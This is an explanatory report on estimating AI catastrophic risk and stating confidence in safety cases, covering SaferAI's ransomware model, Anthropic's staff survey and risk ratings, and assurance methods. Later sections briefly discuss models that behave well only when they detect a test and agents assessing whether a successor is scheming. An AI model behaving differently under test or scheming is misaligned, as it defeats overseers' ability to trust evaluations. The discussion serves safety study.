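Relying on capability thresholds also fails when a threshold is vague or missing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares two models from April 2026 on the same simulated network attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI treated it as "High" risk under its framework and restricted access to some abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 but triggered no threshold, because Anthropic had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic did have a threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but said that "many models already" met it if read literally and that it would probably revise the wording. A company with an explicit risk limit could at least check whether the new wording allows more risk than the old.

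Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so a developer that tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance and one that tolerates 1 in a million could both comply. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its severity, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework with their own thresholds, and as Anterola and colleagues note, it penalizes them for breaking that framework but not for missing a common standard. The EU Code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to model and estimate serious risks. Signatories define their own risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add estimates of risk.

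### Building an estimate for ransomware

SaferAI used Murray and colleagues' six-step method to build the nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One of them covers a criminal group that attacks small businesses with ransomware.

The researchers first combine types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible cyberattacks, and keep a few scenarios that are plausible, common or likely to change with AI. They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of each step and the damage from a successful attack.

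In the third step, the researchers estimate all of these without AI, mainly from statistics and incident reports, and ask a specialist to check the results. To test this check, they secretly changed three of twelve probabilities, along with the explanations, before sending them to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch large errors in a well-documented field, but he is less likely to notice errors that he shares with the researchers.

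The fourth step is to choose tests that indicate how much an AI system could help. The ransomware model uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for attackers whose AI can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The researchers skip any attack step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time, since AI can't raise that rate much. Finally, a simulation combines the estimates into a range for annual damage.

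SaferAI found that both the estimated damage and the uncertainty grow as AI improves. It also found that attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at moving between computers on the network, and that the best AI of late 2025 reverses this order. Defenders can use such comparisons even if the estimate of total damage is far off, because errors in the number of attackers or the damage per attack don't affect which step is harder.

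Comparing the estimated risk with a threshold requires the total, which several simplifications bias. The model gives no probability to routes it leaves out, and the experts' ranges describe average damage rather than the spread between ordinary and enormous attacks. Both probably make the total too low, while assuming that defences stay the same probably makes it too high. SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real losses. Only the ransomware model has a full set of human estimates, which cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks to collect, and the other eight models rely on simulated experts. The tests also become outdated. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best models now solve about 93% of Cybench, so it can no longer distinguish them.

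### How a probability changes the expected harm

Anterola and colleagues express the calculation as

expected annual harm = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose there are 1,000 ransomware attacks a year and each success costs $500,000. The step probabilities that Anterola and colleagues borrow from the ransomware model multiply to an 8.4% chance of success, so the expected harm is $42 million. They then vary the chance of moving through the network between 50% and 80%, and the chance of getting stolen data out between 70% and 95%. This puts the probability of success between about 5% and 12%, and the expected harm between $25 million and $60 million. If the limit is $50 million, whether the model passes depends on the experts' answers about these two steps.

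The result is even more sensitive if the limit applies only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose attackers without AI succeed 6% of the time, which costs $30 million a year.

| Estimated success with AI | Total harm | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | −$5 million |
| 8.4% | $42 million | $12 million |
| 12% | $60 million | $30 million |

Raising the estimate from 8.4% to 12% multiplies the total by 1.43 but the added harm by 2.5. The error matters less if it also affects the estimate without AI. If experts overstate both probabilities by a factor of 1.5, they also overstate the added harm by a factor of 1.5.

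Anterola and colleagues also apply the formula to cybercrime worldwide, which they estimate costs about $500 billion a year without AI. With mostly illustrative inputs, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They compare this with a $1 billion threshold taken from SB 53, although they acknowledge that the law's figure applies to one incident and theirs to a year of mostly small crimes. The estimate is so far above the threshold that it would still exceed it even with large errors. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion, the bottom of their range, the added harm is still about $14 billion.

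However, this robustness is weak evidence about the model, because a limit of $1 billion is 0.2% of $500 billion, and almost any widely available tool that helps criminals would exceed it. The verdict on restricted access is much less certain. A company would have to reduce misuse to about 1.5% of the level under public access, and nobody has measured whether existing checks on users achieve that.

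Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a developer to add safeguards once a model completes a particular 32-step network attack, with a fixed limit on how much text it may process. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, and outsiders can verify it more easily than an estimate of worldwide damage, but the test also has sampling error. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance.

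### Why biological attacks have no number yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but do not calculate a total. The annual number of sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete one, and the number of casualties is hypothetical, so nobody can check experts' estimates of the three inputs against data.

The route an attacker would take is also uncertain. They might synthesize a virus, obtain it from a collection or isolate it from nature, and a model that includes only one route would understate the risk. The available tests of AI mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, where it already does well. If planning succeeds 90% of the time, further help with it can raise the chance of the whole attack by at most 11%. Help with a stage that succeeds 2% of the time could raise that chance far more, but researchers have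 few measurements of AI's effect on producing and releasing a weapon.

Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so a result of 1.97 is little evidence that the true factor is below 2.

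Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold for later use instead of giving a number. The threshold would be met if at least 10% of simulations showed AI more than doubling an attack's chance of success, mainly by helping with the hardest stages. Greater uncertainty generally makes the threshold easier to meet, which is sensible when the harm is so large. But the simulations need expert estimates for those stages, and nobody has yet collected these in a standard way.

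### How far below the threshold an estimate should be

Suppose a procedure's estimates have no bias, and their errors follow a bell curve on a base-10 logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical error is a factor of about 3 in either direction. If a system's true risk is exactly at the limit, 5% of estimates will be too low by more than 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 powers of ten, which is a factor of 6.6. A developer that wants 95% assurance should therefore require an estimate at least 6.6 times below the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the estimate must be no higher than about 1 in 66,000.

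| Typical error (standard deviation) | Margin for 95% assurance | Margin for 99% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a power of ten | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| Half a power of ten | 6.6 times | 15 times |
| One power of ten | 44 times | 212 times |

The rule ensures that a system at or above the risk limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, but more than 5% of the systems that pass can still be too risky. If 90 of 100 systems are just above the limit and the other 10 are far below it, about 4.5 of the 90 will pass along with all 10 safe ones, so almost a third of the approved systems will be too risky.

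A margin also causes some sufficiently safe systems to fail. With a margin of 6.6, a system that is ten times safer than the limit requires will still fail 36% of the time. A company might reduce the margin by asking more experts. If nine experts make independent errors of half a power of ten, the average of their estimates on the logarithmic scale has a third of that error, and the margin falls from 6.6 to 1.9.

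This works only if the experts don't share a bias. The table shows how often a system exactly at the limit would pass if every expert also understated the risk by a factor of 3.

| Procedure | Margin | Chance of passing without bias | Chance of passing with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 6.6 | 5% | 24% |
| Average of nine experts | 1.9 | 5% | 89% |

The larger panel does worse because it has reduced its margin to match its smaller random errors, while its bias is as large as before. A bias of a factor of 3 is realistic. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters gave such different probabilities of extinction caused by AI that at least one group's median must be off by a factor of 2.8 or more.

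A developer can allow for a suspected bias by multiplying the margin, which here raises it to about 20 for a single expert. But the developer has to guess the size of the bias, so it should not give a panel of nine a margin of 1.9 just because the members agree.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

These margins assume that people can report a probability far below the limit, but in a survey at Anthropic in early 2026, respondents could not do this on the survey form.

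Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 was close to a capability threshold for AI research, defined as the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model's scores on the automated tests were just below the level at which the tests could no longer rule out that ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the decision therefore rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

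In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. According to the review, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

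Respondents who thought there was a 0.1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to choose the same answer as those who thought the chance was 49%. Surveying 1,000 people would not have solved this. Suppose Anthropic wanted to keep the risk of a resulting catastrophe below 0.1%. If there was a 49% chance that the model had this ability, the chance of catastrophe given the ability would have to be below about 0.2%, and respondents were not asked about that.

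Five of the sixteen initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

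Contacting only the dissenters can introduce bias even without pressure. Suppose three people misread the question and answer too high, while three others misread it and answer too low. These errors would partly cancel out, but if the company clarifies the question only for the first three, the remaining errors will all favour a finding of safety. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking everyone to reconsider, or by contacting a random sample that included people who had given the lowest answer.

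The wording may have had a similar effect. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

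Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. However, fifteen put the chance below 50%, and the other participant, one of the five dissenters, never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR classed this miscount as a significant issue in its original review but left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

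METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It also noted that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it, which the survey's question did not address. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

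METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, and details of how long each participant had used the model. It suggested tracking other signs of faster progress, such as more efficient algorithms.

If people could enter percentages, Anthropic could also score their forecasts after three months, when the answer is known, and learn whether its employees tend to estimate too high or too low. The next survey, for Mythos Preview, had 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the model's safety documentation.

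### What "low" and "very low" mean

The survey supported one of four verbal ratings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk of sabotage by AI "very low but not negligible". The report's summary gives no probabilities for these ratings. The report does quantify severity, defining a "very large" increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe from sabotage as a rise of half or more.

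Later documents changed the ratings in ways that are hard to interpret without numbers. In its risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the rating in the summary of another model's safety documentation from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Without a stated probability, readers could not work out which rating was right.

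In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the category that had covered sabotage, to "low". In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's specific claims about its models led to a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

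The word therefore combines the estimated risk with the company's confidence in the estimate. Numbers would show the two separately. For example, the best estimate might stay at 0.01% while its 95% upper limit rose from 0.07% to 0.4%. A reader would see that the company had become less certain, and could check whether the upper limit was still acceptable.

The rating for automated research also rose from "very low" to "low". By then, the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). This threshold covers the acceleration that METR had found missing from the February argument. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to a report carried by Webull. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no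 longer showed improvements in the models.

Anthropic retrospectively raised one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had been off on platforms used by contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's reasoning that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. The larger concern was that its earlier assessment had left out a possible source of risk, and more precise estimates of the known sources would not have fixed that omission.

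A company has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that decision is harder to check if the company doesn't publish a probability. But it might reasonably avoid publishing one it cannot defend, since readers could take "0.01%" to reflect more knowledge than sixteen employees have. Anthropic could keep its verbal ratings and give each a probability range, as the IPCC does for climate forecasts. If "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, a reviewer could ask whether the evidence supports the rating, and a staff survey would need answers that distinguish between the two ranges.

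## Stating confidence in a safety case

A safety case, unlike Anthropic's verbal ratings, can state a risk and the confidence in it separately. For example, assessors could be 90% confident in the argument that a model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year.

A developer can often improve one number at the expense of the other. As Barrett and colleagues point out, it is harder to be confident that a system poses no cyber risk at all than that its chance of causing a given amount of damage is below some limit. A decision-maker needs both numbers and also a third, the risk if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them as follows:

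overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong.

Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. With 90% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is 0.59%, including 0.5 percentage points from the chance that the argument is wrong. Halving the claimed risk to 0.05% would lower the total only to about 0.55%, but raising confidence to 99% would lower it to about 0.15%.

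### Combining confidence in the parts

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. It arranges a case as a tree in which evidence supports narrow claims, and those claims support a top claim. A *side-claim* states a condition that a step in the argument depends on, for example that the test conditions resemble real use. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument, and assign probabilities only after dealing with them.

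The paper that introduced the method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), gives two rules for combining the probabilities. The product rule multiplies the confidence in every part, which is correct if all the parts have to hold and they are independent. The other rule adds up the *doubts*, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The doubt in the top claim cannot exceed this sum, however the parts are related. With three parts at 90% each, the product rule gives 73% and the sum of doubts gives at least 70%. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum of doubts does not need it.)

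Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment's main claim is that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will take its model offline within seven days. This depends on three claims, which are that the developer will detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within another five and shut the model down within one more. Each of the three has its own evidence and side-claim. Together with a further side-claim that the steps follow each other without delay, this gives the fragment seven components.

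With illustrative inputs between 60% and 90%, the product rule gave a confidence of about 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each component to reach 95% overall. If all seven components have the same confidence p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum of doubts requires 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 99.29%. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about what a company will do in an emergency. They also had a panel of simulated experts estimate the probability that each of eight known objections to such a case holds, and the panel put seven of them above 60%.

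Even if an assessor does give each of the seven claims 99.3%, a small calibration error can make the resulting 95% confidence in the fragment far too high. If the claims she rates at 99.3% are true only 95% of the time, the product is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so the fragment has a 30% chance of failing instead of 5%. The same calibration error lowers the product further in a case with more claims.

| Components | Overall confidence if each is right 99.3% of the time | If each is right 95% of the time |
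|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 70% |
| 20 | 87% | 36% |
| 50 | 70% | 8% |

An error of this size is mild compared with the overconfidence psychologists have measured, but it is large enough to detect in 100 independent judgments. An assessor whose "99.3%" really means 95% has only about a 4% chance of making at most one mistake, while a well-calibrated assessor has an 84% chance. This test would require 100 comparable claims from past safety cases, along with knowledge of which were true, and no such collection exists for AI.

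### Which formula fits the argument

Both rules penalize thoroughness, because every added claim that is not certain lowers the total. A developer could raise the total by leaving out a relevant assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, and now choose a formula for each step according to how its claims support the conclusion. Their example has three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

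| How the claims relate | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about how they are related (sum of doubts) | at least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent (product) | 61% |
| Each depends on the success of the one before | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem (average) | 85% |
| All rule out the same doubts, so only the strongest counts | 90% |
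| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

(For the third row, they assume the second claim rises to 89% once the first holds, and the third to 95% once both do.)

Changing the formula moves the doubt from 45% to 0.3%, far more than most disagreements about the inputs would. The choice of formula is also a matter of judgment, so a reviewer should check it before looking at the numbers. In Barrett and colleagues' fragment, each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded, and the assessors had already accounted for this in their figures. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that the product rule was correct there and that the low result was not an artefact of the method.

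A weighted average can overstate confidence in a safety case. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby divide a case into three parts, covering two hazards and their combination. They weight the parts 60%, 30% and 10%, and have confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in them, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. This is the right probability if the system will face exactly one of the three situations and the weights are the chances of facing each. But a widely used AI system will probably face all three. If safety requires the claims in all three parts to be true, and the claims are independent, the confidence is only 68%.

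### Tests of the formulas

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 earlier methods of combining confidence. They tried to reproduce each method's published example and then altered it to see whether the method would give an absurd answer. They found counterexamples to nine. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for altering.

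In one group of counterexamples, many strengths hide a serious weakness. If assessors are 99% confident that they have dealt with each of 19 hazards but only 10% confident about a twentieth, the average is still about 95%. In another group, the result depends on how the assessor divides up the argument. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. In a third example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

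Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. Assessors calculate probabilities only after judging every claim true, so they would already have rejected an argument with a claim at 10%. The method also multiplies by the confidence in each side-claim, so if the list of hazards were almost certainly incomplete, the result would fall to 0.009%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example with ten smaller claims contrived. If an assessor splits one test campaign into ten, each part provides weaker evidence than the whole, so her confidence in each should fall.

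The reply deals with the extreme cases, but milder ones can pass the logical check. An assessor might accept a claim at 80% as true, and averaging it with 19 claims at 99% gives 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also calculating the product of the probabilities and the sum of the doubts as a warning, which would help here because the product is about 66%.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods gives accurate results, which is harder to answer than their other objection. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. In the experiment, the method's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they judged the same argument twice. But the researchers used the same experiment to set the method's parameters and to test it. The survey recorded only whether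 experts expected the method to improve accuracy. Bloomfield and Rushby's defence also relies on constructed examples, which can show that a formula gives sensible results but not that systems given 95% confidence turn out safe 95% of the time.

Many practitioners share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves mostly recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and find weak points. This use is safer because an error that affects two versions of an argument equally may leave their ranking unchanged.

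### When the argument itself is wrong

When a calculation gives a very low risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong can be much larger than the risk itself. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which makes the overall risk about 1,000 times what the report calculated.

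A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Flaws can enter through the underlying theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

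Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider used about 30 steps to put the annual risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a flaw in the safety argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected analysis still gave a very low risk.

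Ord and colleagues agree that when probabilities are moderate, a flawed argument might just as easily overstate the risk as understate it. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's figure, the remaining 10% gives an overall risk of about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure.

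The same arithmetic shows how much confidence an AI safety case needs. Suppose the acceptable chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and the chance is 1% if the argument is wrong. Even if there is no risk when the argument is right, assessors must be at least 99% confident in it. If the limit is 1 in a million, they must be 99.99% confident. The seven-part fragment would reach only 95% confidence, even with nearly perfect components.

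The weak point in this reasoning is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest number to estimate. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails, and the developer may have other reasons to think it is safe. But those reasons belong in the safety case, where reviewers can examine them.

### Independent lines of argument

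Ord and colleagues recommend backing up a safety case's first argument with others that do not depend on it. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes the collider produced would quickly evaporate. Its second, included in case the first was wrong, was that black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

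Engineers call this a *multi-legged argument*. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood) relates it to the old advice that two heads are better than one. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares it with using several different versions of a program to make a system more reliable.

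If each leg of an argument supports the whole claim and the doubts about the legs are independent, we can multiply them to get the combined doubt. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. The combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the confidence is 99.5%.

A shared assumption removes most of this gain. Suppose two legs of an AI safety case, with doubts of 5% and 10%, both assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A 4% chance that this assumption is false accounts for 4 percentage points of each leg's doubt. The remaining doubts, 1 and 6 points, are independent of each other if the assumption holds. The probability that both legs fail is then 4% + (1% × 6%) / 96%, or about 4.1%. The second leg therefore lowers the doubt from 5% to only 4.1%, compared with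 0.5% if the two legs were fully independent. Adding a much weaker third leg that does not need the assumption, with an independent doubt of 20%, would lower it to 0.8%. Looking for a different kind of evidence is therefore better than looking for more of the same kind.

Shared assumptions are easy to miss. In another example with invented numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby consider software tests whose expected answers come from the same specification as the software. If the specification is wrong, faulty software can pass. In their model, faulty software passes 33% of the time, but only 13% if the specification first passes a check that it is clear enough to test against.

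The confidence figures for both legs can also include the assessor's initial confidence. Suppose she was 80% confident before seeing either leg, and the first leg alone would have raised her to 95% and the second alone to 90%. Multiplying the doubts (5% × 10%) gives 0.5%, but this counts her initial confidence twice. Updating by likelihood ratios, as in the earlier section on tracing errors, gives 97.7% confidence, which leaves 2.3% doubt, more than four times as much.

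Assessors may be unsure whether two legs are independent. In the software example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by a 90% confidence that the legs are diverse enough, which gives about 90%. This rule seems too harsh, because the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Even if the legs overlap completely, the assessor still has the 95% from the stronger leg. Giving 90% weight to 99.5% and 10% weight to 95% yields about 99%.

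### Assuming the worst about what the expert leaves out

The formulas so far need a number for every part of the argument. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only one or two partial beliefs from the expert, such as "I am 95% confident that this system fails in at most 1 in 10,000 uses". Many sets of beliefs about the failure rate fit that statement. The analyst uses whichever set gives the worst answer when updated on the system's record.

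If an expert is 95% confident that a system's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the worst case before the system has a record is a 95% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance that the system always fails. The expected failure rate is then about 5%. The expert can lower this figure with a second belief about how high the failure rate could be if the claim is wrong. Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula that multiplies the expert's doubt by this highest possible rate. If the expert is sure that the rate cannot exceed 1%, the worst-case expected rate is 95% × 0.01% + 5% × 1%, or about 0.06%.

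A record of successful use can help even more. Suppose the system completes 1,000 uses without failing. This rules out a system that always fails, so the analyst needs a new worst case, which puts the doubtful 5% on a failure rate of about 0.11%. That rate is high enough to matter but low enough to leave a 33% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for a system with a 0.01% failure rate. Updating on the record shrinks the 5% to 1.9%, so the expected failure rate is 98.1% × 0.01% + 1.9% × 0.11%, or about 0.012%.

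The next table shows this worst-case expected rate for longer and shorter records. In the last column, the expert also says she is 50% confident that the system cannot fail at all.

| Uses without failure | One partial belief | With the second belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.029% | 0.024% |
| 1,000 | 0.012% | 0.0064% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.0027% |

With only the first belief, the rate never falls below 0.01%, because the analyst assumes the system is exactly as bad as the expert's claim allows. The second belief removes this floor. It also has a large effect on the result, so it needs its own justification.

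This method tolerates a calibration error well once there is a record of clean uses. If the expert's "95%" should have been 80%, the expected failure rate after 1,000 clean uses is 0.018% instead of 0.012%. With no record, it is 20% instead of 5%. The analyst makes pessimistic assumptions only about what the expert left out, so limiting the effect of an error in her stated confidence depends on the record.

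*Confidence*, by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, argues that a proper assessment of risk requires a number for confidence in the claim. Conservative inference makes modest use of such a number, but it assumes that past uses resemble future ones and that people can see each failure and recover from it. These conditions might hold for an AI filter that blocks dangerous requests, if testers can try it thousands of times. They do not hold for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because it could build up a perfect record before causing harm. People also cannot observe 1,000 opportunities for a global catastrophe to learn how often one occurs.

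### Safety assessments from automated research

AI developers may soon rely on AI agents for much of the evidence in their safety cases. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which agents research whether a next-generation agent is safe. The result is an *overall safety assessment*, a calibrated estimate of the probability that the new agent is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

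Small calibration errors accumulate over a series of assessments. If five assessments in a row each have a 99% chance of being right, there is a 95% chance that all of them are. If each actually has a 95% chance, the chance that all five are right falls to 77%.

Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about how an assessment combines its evidence. They imagine ten papers by AI agents that each suggest the next agent is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI models behave. For example, suppose an assessor starts at 50%, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the assessor treats the papers as independent, the odds against scheming are 59,049 to 1, or about a 0.002% chance of scheming. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would look reassuring whether the agent was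 scheming or not. The chance of scheming is then about 4.8%, nearly 3,000 times as high, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at about that level.

Each of these papers could be careful and correct about its own uncertainty, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Human research also has shared assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model share their weights and training data. If training rewarded them using a flawed measure of quality, they will all have learned the same flaw. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby revealing to the model being evaluated that it is in a test.

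The volume of AI-written research adds to the difficulty. Three papers can have a dependency even if no two of them do, and the number of such groups grows quickly with the number of papers. Dependencies can also appear suddenly, for instance when a new agent gains an ability that many earlier papers assumed agents lacked. An agent could select a few key papers for people to read, but then the assessment would depend on that agent's judgment of which papers matter.

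Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian networks, which safety engineers already use to represent dependencies, might help. Software can calculate the effect of a dependency once someone has added it to the network. But according to Bloomfield and Rushby, software cannot derive the network from the safety argument, because the argument does not show how its claims depend on each other. A person therefore has to identify the dependencies, such as the theory that the ten papers share.

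Bowkis and colleagues also propose two ways to measure how well people and agents do this work. In the first, agents predict sets of related events whose outcomes are known, which would show whether they combine correlated evidence correctly. In the second, one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. A poor result would be a clear warning, but a good one would be less informative because the hidden errors would be ones somebody had already thought of.

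## Measuring preferences with gambles, ratings and choices

The probabilities in a safety case describe what might happen, but a probability can also measure how much a person values an outcome. There is no fact to check that kind of probability against, so any error has to be prevented by the way the question is asked or removed by the calculation that follows.

### How a standard gamble goes wrong

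In a standard gamble, a person might choose between living with chronic back pain and having an operation that either restores full health (utility 1) or kills her (utility 0). If she would accept the operation only when its chance of success is at least 90%, the usual calculation gives back pain a utility of 0.9. *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-Dependent Model for Risky Choices* (1995) calls this method the accepted gold standard for medical decisions, but warns that a general dislike of gambles makes poor health look better than it is.

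The calculation assumes that a 90% chance counts for exactly 90% in her decision. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) tested this assumption by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. In this pattern, called *probability weighting*, unlikely outcomes count for more than their probability and likely ones for less. It differs from the errors of judgment described earlier because the students knew the exact chances.

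Tversky and Kahneman described the weight w that people give to a probability p with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, there is no distortion. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. When γ is 0.61, a 90% chance has a weight of 0.71. A person whose utility for back pain is 0.71 will therefore ask for a 90% chance of success, and the analyst will record a utility of 0.9.

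This error can reverse a decision. Suppose a health service weights each year of life by its utility, and can either cure one person's back pain for ten years or give another person two more years in full health. If life with back pain has a utility of 0.9, the cure is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 year in full health, so the service should choose the longer life. If the utility is 0.71, the cure is worth 2.9 years and is the better choice. *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2008) cites a real case in which the method of measuring preferences affected the recommended treatment for prostate cancer.

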